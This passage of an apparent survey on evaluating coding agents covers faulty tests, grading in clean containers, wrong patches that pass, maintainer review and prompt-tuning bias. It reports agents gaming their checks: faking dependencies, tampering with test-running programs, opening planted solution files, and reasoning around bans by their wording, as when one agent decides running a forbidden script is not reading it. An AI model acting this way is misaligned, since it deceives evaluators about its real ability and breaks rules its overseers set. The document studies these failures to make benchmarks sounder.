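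This is cleaner evidence than a comparison of new runs, because neither the statement nor the patches changed. The original test rejected patches that did what the statement asked. Repairing the test was better than adding its requirement to the statement, because that would have meant telling agents to do something nobody wanted.

Loosening a test too far lets wrong patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu checked that each new test rejects the unfixed code and accepts the reference patch, but these checks don't show whether it rejects plausible but wrong patches. In a task from pylint, their loosened test accepts any absolute file path that contains the tool's name. A correct fix passes, but so would a patch that stored its files in /tmp/pylint, which the issue gives no reason to do. An evaluator who loosens a test should collect or write some plausible wrong patches and confirm that the new test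 rejects them.

Neither V2's rule nor its opposite suits every defect. If the test requires a particular name or wording, a short addition to the statement is the simplest repair and carries little risk. If the test contradicts a reasonable reading of the statement, the test should change, provided someone can check the new version properly. If the test checks the internals of the reference patch, discarding the task is usually less work than repairing it.

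### When the statement gives away the solution

An evaluator can ensure that a task statement omits nothing by describing the reference patch in full, but then the agent only has to transcribe it. V2's engineers found this problem in a task from tutanota, an encrypted email program. The original statement identified the function and the call within it where the error handling had to change, so the agent had little left to do to find the bug. The repaired version specifies only which errors the program must report and what they must become by the time they reach the code that handles passwords.

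People find it hard to agree on whether a task statement reveals the solution. Engineers rejected the flags on 45 tasks in V2, and 26 of those flags claimed that it did. In *Longtail-SWE*, an auditing agent replaced revealing passages with "[HIDDEN]" in 56 of the 202 tasks.

*Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) splits the decision into which names to reveal and how much to say about each. Its rule is to reveal only names that connect the new code and the new tests, usually functions or classes that the reference patch defines and the tests use. A name that the two don't share cannot cause an unfair failure, so the agent is free to choose its own.

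For each name, the recommended hint gives the kind of thing it is, the file it belongs in and, for a function, its signature (the inputs it takes). In a SWE-Bench Pro task from Ansible, a tool for managing computers, the tests import a new function called `get_best_parsable_locale`. The recommended hint gives its file and signature. The full hint also specifies the system command to run, the language settings to prefer and the error to raise, and is thirteen times as long.

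The experiment removed the existing lists of requirements and interfaces from 68 SWE-Bench Pro tasks whose tests use new names, then gave three models different amounts of information about those names:

| Model | No hint | Names only | Names, files and signatures | With descriptions of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 10.3% | 22.1% | 29.4% | 27.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 2.9% | 10.3% | 14.7% | 23.5% |
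| GPT 5.6 Luna | 55.9% | 54.4% | 73.5% | 57.4% |

All three models did much better once they were given the names, files and signatures. Descriptions of behaviour had no consistent effect here, but each model attempted each task only once, so differences of a few tasks mean little. In a separate test, DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 72.1 percent with both descriptions and signatures. The descriptions had a different layout in that test, and the large discrepancy (27.9 against 72.1 percent) is a reason not to rely heavily on either figure.

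Varying which names are revealed shows more clearly whether they give away the solution. On a larger set of 131 tasks, the narrowest rule revealed only the names that the tests use, about one per task, while the broadest revealed seventeen. GPT 5.6 Luna solved 77 tasks with no names, 91 with the narrowest rule and 95 with the broadest. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 11, 17 and 29. Most of GPT 5.6 Luna's gain therefore came from names it needed to be graded fairly. DeepSeek gained more from the extra names, which no test refers to, so they probably helped by revealing some of the solution's structure.

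The narrow rule still cannot make every task fair, because withheld tests can require more than particular names. It would not cover the requirement that Django's date widget return "0-0-0" or that vuls drop the .app ending. If the tests for the Ansible function check for a particular error, the short hint would omit that too. Evaluators still have to read the tests for values and behaviour that the statement must mention, and this is the hardest part of the job to automate.

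A fuller statement also changes what the benchmark measures, even if it reveals nothing about the solution. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats working from an original issue and working from a curated specification as different test conditions, and recommends reporting where added requirements came from and when they were added. Users often write reports as incomplete as the ones in SWE-bench. An agent that does well on V2 has shown that it can carry out a clear request, but it may still be poor at noticing when a request is unclear and asking about it.

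### Scores on the repaired benchmark

Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4 percent on V2 (95 percent confidence interval 98.4 to 99.8). Claude Fable 5.1 resolves 99.1 percent, Kimi K3 97.5 percent, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the weakest of the eleven systems, 87.2 percent. It is therefore safe to say that most of the failures leading models used to have on SWE-Bench Pro did not show a limit on their ability to write code. It is less certain how much of the improvement comes from fairer task statements, because the repairs also fixed the grading scripts and the newer systems are stronger.

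Dan and colleagues also report a Hard split of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on this split range from 52.9 percent for Haiku 5.5 to 98.0 percent for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are tied on the other 591 tasks, but GPT-6 Astra solves 46 of the hard tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash solves 30. The final review changed the statements of 39 of the 51 tasks after selection, so some may have qualified because their statements were unclear rather than because the programming was difficult.

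## Running the tests, and what a pass shows

Even when the task statement and the tests agree, the grade can be wrong, because a program still has to run the tests on the agent's work and interpret the results. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues grade each patch in five steps:

1. Collect the agent's change by comparing its files with the base commit.
2. Restore the test files that the agent changed.
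3. Apply the *test patch*, the file that contains the withheld tests.
4. Run the tests.
5. Search the printed output for the name and result of each required test, using a small program called a *parser*.

The original SWE-Bench Pro grader had faults in several of these steps. For 253 Go tasks, it ran the whole repository's tests although only some counted, and some runs exceeded the memory or time limit. On some Python tasks, a testing tool launched as many as 128 processes for a small file and crashed before running any tests. The V2 grader runs only the Go packages that contain required tests, and it limits the Python tool to four processes.

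Parsers are easy to get wrong because every testing tool prints its results differently. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that Django prints some results over two lines, with the test's name on the first and a description on the second. SWE-bench's parser recorded the description as the name, so one task has a required test called "Regression for #9362". When they corrected the parser, the lists of required tests changed for 271 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 79 patches that had passed turned out to be wrong.

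### The agent's own container or a clean one

In its 2025 study, METR ran the withheld tests in the container where the agent had worked, to avoid failures caused by differences in installed software. Dan and colleagues instead apply the patch to a fresh container made from the same image, so that nothing the agent did outside the patch can affect the grade.

METR's method avoids penalizing an agent that had to repair its environment. If the image lacks a package that the work requires and the agent installs it, the patch will pass in the agent's container but fail in a fresh one, and the evaluator is at fault. But if the agent chose to add a package and did not record it in the project's files, the patch should fail, because a maintainer who merged it would get broken software.

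The fresh container protects against tampering. The original grader restored the test files but not the installed programs that run them, so an agent could pass by altering those programs without editing the project. Dan and colleagues confirmed this with a scripted agent. In real runs, the fresh container exposed the fake dependencies mentioned earlier, which came from Gemini 3.8 Flash (on three tasks), Claude Opus 5 and Inkling.

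Grading in the agent's own container doesn't prevent every software mismatch either. The 13 crashes caused by conflicting Node versions happened in a side study that graded this way. A clean container would probably have avoided most of them, because the patch would normally not include the rebuilt modules that caused them.

For the main V2 results, Dan and colleagues grade each patch both ways. If the two grades disagree, they grade it twice more in clean containers and take the majority of the three clean results. This rule also reduces the harm from flaky tests. If a flaky test fails a correct patch in 10 percent of gradings, and the gradings are independent, the rule rejects the patch about 3 percent of the time.

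Running the tests in a clean container does not remove a forgery that is part of the patch, such as an imitation of a missing library. Dan and colleagues search the patches for warning signs, including large new folders that resemble someone else's library, but this finds only the tricks they thought of. The submitted program also runs during grading, and a clean container does not help if the program can read the expected outputs then, as in the trial attack on *Multi-step SWE*.

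The clean grade is the better one to report. METR could do without it because it had few enough runs to check passing submissions by hand for cheating. The grade from the agent's own container is still worth recording. If the two grades differ, the cause is either tampering or something missing from the image, and someone can read the log to find out which.

### Correct patches that the grader rejected

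An honest agent can also fail because of how the grader handles its files. In one V2 task, the agent has to replace an old setting in flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The project's tests read a sample configuration file that lists every option. A correct patch updates that file, and the test patch edits it too.

A patch contains the lines to change and the lines that should surround them. The old grader restored test code but deliberately left test data alone, so the test patch could not be applied to the sample file, which the agent had changed. The grader therefore could not add the withheld tests, and it counted the run as a failure. Such conflicts caused 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 to fail on the original benchmark. The V2 grader first restores every file that the test patch touches, and no run by either system failed this way.

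This fault penalized thorough work, because an agent that left the sample file out of date would have avoided the conflict. A trial run with the reference patch would probably not have exposed the fault, since the test patch contained the human's edit to the sample file.

Restoring test data carries a smaller risk. The V2 grader also undoes the agent's changes to other test data, with exceptions for the six tasks whose reference patches change such data. If an agent finds a different correct solution that needs a change to test data, the grader may undo part of that solution.

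Another fault made the grader test the wrong code. Python stores a compiled copy of each source file and reuses it if the file's size and timestamp still match. Some agents temporarily set their changes aside, presumably to see how the old code behaved, and then restored them. This could leave a compiled copy of the old code whose recorded size and timestamp matched the restored file, so the grader ran the unfixed program. The V2 grader deletes compiled copies before it runs the tests.

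### Wrong patches that pass

If the grader works, a pass shows that the agent's code succeeded on the required tests, but it shows little about inputs those tests leave out. One SWE-bench task concerns `PolyFit`, a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. The task is to make it handle missing data, but the original test covers only data with gaps in both x and y. One agent's patch removed the gaps from each list separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. The patch passed the test, but it fails when only x has a gap.

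Researchers have tried several ways of counting such patches. The first large attempt relied on reading. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, compared 251 passing patches by GPT-4 with the reference patches. They judged 32 incorrect and 37 incomplete, and put another 9 down to weak tests because they changed different files or functions from the reference patch. In a further 82 cases, the issue or its comments had given away the solution. Without all of these, the model's score fell from 12.47 to 3.97 percent. (The paper also gives 5.49 percent, a figure that seems to include 35 patches whose logs did not confirm a pass.)

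Some of these judgements are doubtful. Aleithan and colleagues call one Django patch incorrect because it reverses only the keys of a dictionary, while the reference patch reverses the whole dictionary. But in Python, reversing a dictionary yields just its keys in reverse order, so the two patches, as described, should give the same result. A patch to a different file can also be a correct fix.

Running more tests depends less on a reader's judgement. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) point out that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human pull request changed. They ran each project's full test suite on 877 passing patches from three agents. They ignored tests that check only formatting, and they repeated any test that counted against a patch 20 times with the reference patch to exclude flaky ones. The agents' scores fell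 by 4.5 points on average. One of the patches that failed encoded session data in a form that Django's existing decoder could not read.

An evaluator can fix this part of the problem by requiring patches to pass more of the project's existing tests, without writing new ones. But each additional required test makes it more likely that a flaky result or a crash will fail a correct patch.

The remaining studies used language models to write new tests. In *UTBoost*, GPT-4o wrote the tests, and two of the researchers reviewed every case in which the agent's patch and the reference patch behaved differently. They found 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with inadequate tests. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, used GPT-5 to write wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and then new tests that catch them.

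| Source | How the researchers checked passing patches | Share judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Aleithan and colleagues | Read 251 patches | 31% |
| Wang and colleagues | Ran all the project's tests on 877 patches | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Also generated new tests and read a sample | About 11% |
| *UTBoost* | Ran new tests on 584 patches for 26 tasks | 15.7% |
| *SWE-ABS* | Ran new tests on 11,041 patches for the whole benchmark | 19.8% |

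The highest of the figures for rejected patches on SWE-bench Verified is from *SWE-ABS*, whose new tests would lower the top score in December 2025 from 78.8 to 62.2 percent and move that agent from first place to fifth. That figure is probably too high. The researchers found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the reference patch. They loosened these tests and kept the tasks, but the loosened tests still rejected at least one passing patch on 45 of the 53 tasks (85 percent), compared with 206 of the other 447 (46 percent). Some of these tests may therefore still be too strict. Without those 53 tasks, the share of rejected patches is 15.2 percent.

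The main example in *SWE-ABS* is debatable too. The task is to change how Django passes a database password to another program. The new test uses a password that is a number instead of text, and 25 patches that had passed the original tests fail it. The reference patch handles such passwords, but the issue, as summarized in *SWE-ABS*, does not mention them. The attempt to make the tests stronger therefore introduced another unstated requirement.

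Wang and colleagues were more cautious about differences from the reference patch, which their generated tests exposed in 29.6 percent of the passing patches. They examined 77 of these patches and judged 22 certainly wrong and 4 correct. They could not judge the other 51 because the issues did not specify the intended behaviour. Counting only the certain cases gives the estimate that 11 percent of passing patches are wrong, which inflates scores by about 6.4 points (the abstract gives 6.2). If all 51 were wrong too, the share would be about 31 percent. The lower figure is more appropriate for judging agents, since a patch that meets all the requirements in the issue meets the V2 standard even if it differs from the maintainers' version.

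So perhaps one in ten passing patches from late-2024 agents on SWE-bench Verified was wrong. The rate may be higher or lower for newer agents. Choosing a harder benchmark does not solve the problem. The tests written for *SWE-ABS* lowered scores on a sample of SWE-Bench Pro by 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified. For V2, Dan and colleagues discarded 33 tasks with inadequate tests instead of writing better tests, which avoided adding new strict tests but left fewer tasks.

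### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A maintainer deciding whether to merge a patch also considers how it is written. In a March 2026 study by METR, four maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches covered 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The reviewers did not know who had written each patch.

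The same maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches. They accepted only 68 percent, even though the projects had merged every one. METR therefore treats 68 percent as the highest acceptance rate to expect from any set of patches, and divides each model's acceptance rate by it.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, passes the tests on 60, and the maintainers accept 24 of those patches. The unadjusted gap is 36 points. Dividing 24 by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of about 35 percent, which leaves a gap of 25 points. In METR's actual results, acceptance was on average 34.9 points below the test score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards.

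The adjustment assumes that all the human patches deserved to be merged, and that reviewers wrongly reject good patches by agents as often as good patches by people. That is reasonable if the rejections reflect differences in taste. There is some evidence that they do, since the reviewers rated about 85 percent of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable. But METR acknowledges that reviewers may have recognized some of the human patches. If that made them more lenient, an unfamiliar patch of the same quality would have less than a 68 percent chance of being accepted, and the true gap would be smaller than 24 points.

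Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. In the example, they accept 40 percent of the patches that pass the tests, so METR's method gives 59 percent as the share that are good. If reviewers also accept one bad patch in ten, the share of good patches *g* has to satisfy 0.68*g* + 0.10(1 − *g*) = 0.40, which gives 52 percent, so the true gap would be larger than the method estimates.

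The small number of human patches matters more. With 47 patches, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 68 percent runs from roughly 55 to 81 percent. In the example, the adjusted gap could then be anywhere from 16 to 30 points. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. There is clearly a gap, but the estimate of 24.2 points is much less certain than it looks.

METR also counts every patch that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found a wrongly rejected patch on only one issue. Aggarwal and Hu found that many failed patches passed once they had loosened overly strict tests. Both findings can be true, because METR's reviewers could turn down a working patch if they disliked how it was written. Their verdicts therefore support METR's assumption about merging but do not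 show that the tests rarely reject working code.

### Faulty tests and narrow tests

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection, which shows whether the tests were at fault. If a patch does not fix the issue or breaks other code, the tests should not have passed it, and better tests could have caught the problem. If the patch works but is verbose or ignores the project's conventions, the tests correctly passed it, because they check whether the code does what the issue requires. The evaluation is still sound in that case, but its score measures only whether the code works.

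Both kinds of rejection occurred. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more accepted patches than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but also more patches that passed the tests without resolving the issue. Claude Opus 4's acceptance rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. The main change was that fewer patches failed the tests and more had poor code quality as their only fault. This progress raised the test score, but nearly all of it would be missing from a count of mergeable patches.

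As METR stresses, a low acceptance rate does not show that the agents could not write mergeable code, since they had only one attempt and no review comments to respond to. The size of the change may also matter. The human patches in this study changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in METR's 2025 hand review, where none of the agent's submissions was mergeable.

Evaluators who want to know whether a project could use an agent's work need reviewers as well as tests. They should also give the agent the project's standards and a chance to respond to comments. Strong tests are enough for comparing how well agents fix bugs, as long as nobody reports the score as the share of issues an agent can resolve without help.

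## Revising the agent's instructions

In the first runs of a new evaluation, some agents usually fail for trivial reasons, such as pushing their work to the wrong branch or stopping to ask a question that nobody will answer. Rewriting the instructions and running the agents again can make the result fairer, but an evaluator who keeps rewriting until the agents pass may end up doing part of their work.

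### Three kinds of revision

Suppose some agents fail the Django username task and the evaluator adds one sentence to the instructions. The sentence could serve any of three purposes:

| Purpose | Example | Where it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Removing confusion about the set-up | "Leave your changes in the working folder and do not create a branch." | Every task in this evaluation |
| Drawing out ability | "Reproduce the bug before you edit anything, and check afterwards that it is gone." | Most bug fixes in any project |
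| Coaching | "In Python, `$` also matches just before a final newline." | This task and a few like it |

Researchers call the second kind *elicitation*, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has.

In its elicitation guidelines, METR (2024) sorts an agent's failures in a similar way. A "spurious" failure, such as a scaffold accidentally cutting off part of the task statement, is unrelated to ability, and a fix that works on one set of tasks will work on nearly all others. A "real" failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept, has no obvious fix. A "tradeoff" has an easy fix for the tasks at hand, but that fix could make performance worse on others. For example, telling an agent to check every step may help on short tasks but use up its budget on long ones. METR describes its recommendations as informed guesses and had not tested whether failures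 fall into these groups.

The wording of a revision does not always show which kind it is. Suppose agents often correct one of Django's two username checks and forget the other, so the evaluator adds, "Look for other places with the same bug." This is good advice in any project and looks like elicitation, but the evaluator chose it over other good advice because it repairs a failure on a task that counts towards the score. The same sentence would be fine if the evaluator had added it after watching agents on other tasks.

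### Why fairness requires some revision

The evaluator should explain in the instructions how to submit work, because the agent has no other way to know. A programmer in the same position would ask a colleague. If the agent fixes the bug but submits the wrong branch, the failure doesn't measure its programming ability.

Confusion of this kind is common. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran 9 models on 9 benchmarks and used a language model to search some of the logs for problems. On three of the benchmarks, agents met an obstacle, such as a missing file or a crashed browser, in roughly 40 percent of failed tasks, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. The instructions in AssistantBench, a test of web research, were to return a blank answer if the agent could not find the information, but the scaffold's instructions were to return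 an answer and set a separate marker to "false". Some models returned an explanation of why they had no answer, which the grader treated as their answer.

Models can also misjudge their situation even when their instructions contain no contradiction. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), GPT-5 often ended its runs in the Codex scaffold by offering to do more if the user wanted, although there was no user. It is fair to add a sentence explaining that nobody will reply, because it describes the set-up without helping with the task.

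Elicitation needs a different argument, because an agent that never tests its code has arguably shown a real weakness. A score from a bare prompt would understate what people get from the same model in practice, since developers of coding tools already build advice on how to work into their products. Claude Code and Codex, for example, tell models to keep to-do lists on long tasks. METR has a further reason for elicitation because it measures whether models have dangerous abilities. Users of a widely available model will try many ways of prompting it, so an evaluator who tries only one may underestimate the risk.

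Some evidence supports advising agents to run tests. Dan and colleagues found that, for all three models in their scaffold comparison, runs with tests after the last edit had roughly twice the odds of solving the task. For an agent that otherwise solves 90 percent of tasks, doubling the odds would raise the success rate to about 95 percent. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that checked their results were between 13 and 87 percent more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Neither finding shows that telling an agent to test would have the same effect, because an agent may reach the testing stage because the task is easy. Dan and colleagues controlled for the scaffold, programming language and run length, but not for task difficulty.

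Sensible advice can also make an agent perform worse. AssistantBench's instructions tell agents not to guess, and Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes withheld correct answers because it was not sure it had found enough information. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents have to build other agents, for example one that makes slide presentations. One piece of general advice on building agents lowered the average score on the slide task from 29.6 to 7.4, and a second left it unchanged. Each average comes from only three builds, but the results are a reason to test advice before adopting it.

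### The best of five prompts

The main objection to revising the instructions is that it inflates the score if the evaluator revises and measures on the same tasks, even when none of the revisions makes the agent better or worse at such tasks.

METR's 2025 study used 18 tasks. If an agent with a true pass rate of 38 percent attempts that many tasks once each, the standard error of its score, which is the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate, is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 18) ≈ 0.114, or about 11 points. If an evaluator tries five equally good prompts with independent results and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be on average about 1.16 standard errors, or 13 points, above the true rate. The evaluator will then report about 51 percent for an agent that passes 38 percent of the time.

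The bias grows with the number of prompts and shrinks with the number of tasks:

| Prompts tried | 18 tasks | 100 tasks | 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 points | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| 5 | 13.3 points | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |
| 20 | 21.4 points | 9.1 points | 4.1 points |

These figures assume that the results of different prompts are independent, but every prompt faces the same tasks. If the 18 tasks happen to be easy, all five prompts benefit, so only variation from run to run can help one prompt beat another by luck. If differences between tasks account for a share *s* of the variance in whether a run succeeds, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − *s*). In the V2 scaffold comparison, the task accounted for 32 percent of the variance, which would reduce the bias for five prompts and 18 tasks from 13 points to 11. A share of 80 percent would reduce it to 6.

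Prompt selection can affect rankings even on a large benchmark like V2, which has 642 tasks. For a system that solves 95 percent of them, picking the best of five equally good prompts would raise the score by up to 1 point. GLM-5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash are all within 0.7 points of one another on V2, so an evaluator who tuned the prompt for only one of them could change their order by luck alone.

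Running the winning prompt again on the same tasks removes this bias, because the luck will not repeat, but the effect of coaching remains. A prompt that explains how Python treats `$` will help with the Django task on every run.

### Do the gains carry over to other tasks?

The best evidence on coaching comes from systems that revise instructions automatically. One model attempts a set of tasks, and another reads the logs and results and rewrites the scaffold's prompts, tools or code. Then the cycle repeats. Researchers call this *harness evolution* ("harness" is another word for scaffold). A human evaluator who revises a prompt between runs does the same thing more slowly.

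Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, used it on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. When they revised and measured on the same tasks, three models' average single-attempt score rose from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. They then revised on 45 tasks, used 10 more to choose the best version, and measured on the remaining 34, where the average was 63.2 percent both before and after revision.

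They conclude that the method is prone to severe overfitting, producing scaffolds fitted to particular tasks. These numbers don't support so strong a conclusion. The gain on the original tasks was only 2.1 points, and 34 tasks with two runs each are too few to rule out a real gain of that size. The results do show that automatic revision helped very little here. Giving the original scaffold five attempts at each task and keeping one that passed the tests raised the score to 82.0 percent.

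Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, looked for the source of such gains. They compared each revised scaffold with the original scaffold given the same amount of computing, and with a version of the revised scaffold that had any shortcuts removed. In the 21 experiments with a clear gain, shortcuts specific to the benchmark accounted for 54 percent of it on average and extra computing for 14 percent. The worst case came from ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to find and move objects. The revised scaffold was a 503-line program with a table of where objects tend to be, such as tomatoes on countertops. It solved every task used for the revision without calling the model.

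In four of the five SWE-bench experiments with a clear gain, Ding and colleagues found no shortcuts, and they attributed 94 to 100 percent of the improvement to neither shortcuts nor extra computing. But in two of those four, the revised scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks. They therefore treat the part of a gain that neither factor explains as an upper limit on real improvement. Rereading a prompt for obvious coaching is not enough for a human evaluator, because a prompt that contains only reasonable advice can still work less well on new tasks.

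Similarly, *TransHarness* (2026) reports that gains on the tasks used for revision can turn into losses on a different benchmark. In *AgentSWE*, the agents built by coding agents averaged 70.3 on the cases available during development and 31.5 on held-out cases. A third of the held-out runs produced no valid result, so not all of that gap is overfitting.

### Separate tasks and a frozen prompt

The standard remedy is to revise the instructions using development tasks, freeze the instructions, and only then run the final tasks. METR's guidelines follow this order. Under them, evaluators should be suspicious if the agent scores much higher on the development tasks than on the final ones, or if it fails in different ways on the two sets. They should then try a less heavily tuned agent on the final tasks to see whether the tuning hurt performance.

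An evaluator with only 18 tasks may not want to set any aside for revising the instructions. Measuring on nine of them would raise the standard error from 11 to 16 points. But development tasks don't need withheld tests if they are only meant to show whether agents understand how to submit their work, because an evaluator can see that in the logs. METR's 2025 study used only issues with unit tests, so issues without tests could have served as development tasks.

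How much the development tasks should differ from the final tasks depends on the claim the evaluator wants to make. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) proposes that the more general an agent is supposed to be, the more the held-out material should differ from the material its developers worked with. To measure how well an agent fixes bugs in Django, an evaluator can use other Django bugs as development tasks. For a claim about Python projects in general, the development and final tasks should come from different projects. Otherwise, a prompt could raise the score by explaining how Django's tests work, and nobody would notice.

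When *AI Agents That Matter* appeared, few benchmarks met this standard. Of the 17 it examined, 5 had suitable held-out material or planned to add some. Its main example is STeP, then the top agent on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of popular websites. STeP scored 35.8 percent, more than double the score of the benchmark's own best agent. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's tasks, such as reaching a user's profile by adding a particular ending to the site's address. A small change to the site's addresses would have broken that procedure. The developers did nothing improper, since they set out to build procedures for tasks known in advance, but the score does not measure how well the agent uses websites in general.

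METR's guidelines make an exception for spurious failures. Even during the final run, an evaluator may repair the problem and rerun the task, or count the run as a success. This suits METR's purpose, which is to avoid underestimating what a model can do. It is a poor rule for comparing models, because the evaluator corrects unlucky failures without checking for lucky passes. For a comparison, it would be better to repair the fault and rerun every model on that task, including those that passed.

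Evaluators should also publish the final prompt, the number of versions they tried, and the tasks they tried them on. Readers can then check the prompt for coaching and use the number of versions to estimate the bias from picking the best one. METR published its full prompt in 2025 and said which parts it had mainly revised, but not how many versions it had tried or on which tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models revise scaffolds, provides an example of a complete record. It saves every version of the scaffold, limits how many trial runs each model can use, and blocks access to the held-out tasks during the search.

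Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an "audit trail" covering points including leakage checks and the hidden requirements in the tests. The history of the prompt also belongs in that trail, because keeping it takes almost no effort and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

### Equal effort for each model

A prompt that an evaluator revised while watching one model may suit that model better than others, including other versions of the same model. *AgentSPEX* (2026) compares two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Live-SWE-agent's score fell from 78.0 to 71.2 percent with the newer model, while the simpler mini-SWE-agent's fell only from 76.8 to 75.6 percent. An evaluator using only Live-SWE-agent would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was much worse than Opus 4.5. *AgentSPEX* presents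 a rival system, so its choice of comparison may not be neutral.

An evaluator can give every model the same frozen prompt or spend the same effort revising a prompt for each. Using the same prompt takes less work and is easier to check, but it can favour whichever model the prompt suits. Revising a prompt for each model is closer to how companies use models, since they adapt their prompts to the model they have chosen. The evaluator should then give each model the same number of revisions on the same development tasks, rather than the same number of hours, because evaluators get faster with practice.

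How much this matters depends on how much the scaffold can change a score. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such time limit.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
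|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.3 percent of the variance in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7 percent for the model. Most of the variance comes from differences between tasks and from chance, so even an important factor will explain only a small share, as Inkling's results show. The scaffold also affected how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) were used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with nearly the same score in both.

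In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues found larger effects. They compared scaffolds built for particular benchmarks with a general one that they used on several. On a small version of SWE-bench Verified, the specialized scaffold did better in 11 of 12 comparisons. Across benchmarks, the general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of 24 comparisons. Claude models did better in one web-browsing scaffold and OpenAI's models in another, so a comparison using only one of them would have favoured one company.

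The scaffold probably mattered less in V2 because all three of its scaffolds are general coding tools and newer models need less help. METR's comparison fits this explanation. Opus 4.5 did about as well in METR's simple ReAct scaffold as in Claude Code, and GPT-5 did no better in Codex than in METR's other scaffold, Triframe, even though companies had optimized Claude Code and Codex for their own models. METR suggests this is unsurprising because people mostly use those products interactively, while METR's agents work alone.

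In Kapoor and colleagues' study, the official scaffold for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, accidentally went beyond elicitation and coached the model. The worked examples it gave the model included actual tasks from the benchmark. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they discarded the results. An evaluator who adopts somebody else's scaffold should therefore read its prompts and examples first.

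### Telling agents not to cheat

Instructions can also change how often agents cheat. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, measured this by planting an opportunity. In each of the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, they added a folder called `admin` with the reference solution and the withheld tests, and a program that recorded any access to those files. They then ran five agents on every task under five conditions. In one they left the prompt unchanged, and in the others they added an instruction that was progressively more specific. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened at least one of the planted files:

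| Added instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| There may be a vulnerability; avoid it | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| There may be an information leak; do not exploit it | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Do not access files with the solution or tests | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
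| Do not read the contents of `admin` | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

For the four agents other than Gemini, the vaguest warning roughly halved the rate, from 33 to 18 percent overall, and naming the forbidden files almost eliminated it. Gemini's rate was higher with the vague warning than with none. That increase could be chance, since each agent attempted each task only once per condition, but the warning clearly did not work for Gemini. In one run, Gemini concluded that using the planted solution was legitimate problem-solving rather than an exploit.

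Some agents followed the wording of a rule but not its purpose. GLM-5.2 ran the solution script, then considered the ban on reading the folder and reasoned that running a file might not count as reading it. After the warning about a leak, Claude Opus 5 looked up the password-cracking method in a reference solution, reasoning that the method was different from the answer.

Roth and colleagues call their rates a lower bound because they detect only the two hacks they planted. That is true of these environments, but the rates don't show how often agents would cheat in a well-built one, which would have no folder of solutions to find. The rates may also include innocent cases. The note in the folder, as printed, gives the files' purpose but no instruction to keep out. In one run with no added instruction, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report, and offered to redo the work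 without them. A programmer who found such a folder in a project might do the same.

Instructions have had similar effects on ordinary benchmarks. Adams and colleagues added a sentence to the SWE-Bench Pro prompts forbidding agents to use online solutions or to copy from other branches, tags or logs in the repository. They report, without giving figures, that the sentence reduced this behaviour but did not end it in early tests on a version of their model that was especially prone to hacking. In 2025, some of METR's agents found the human's pull request despite a rule against looking at later code.

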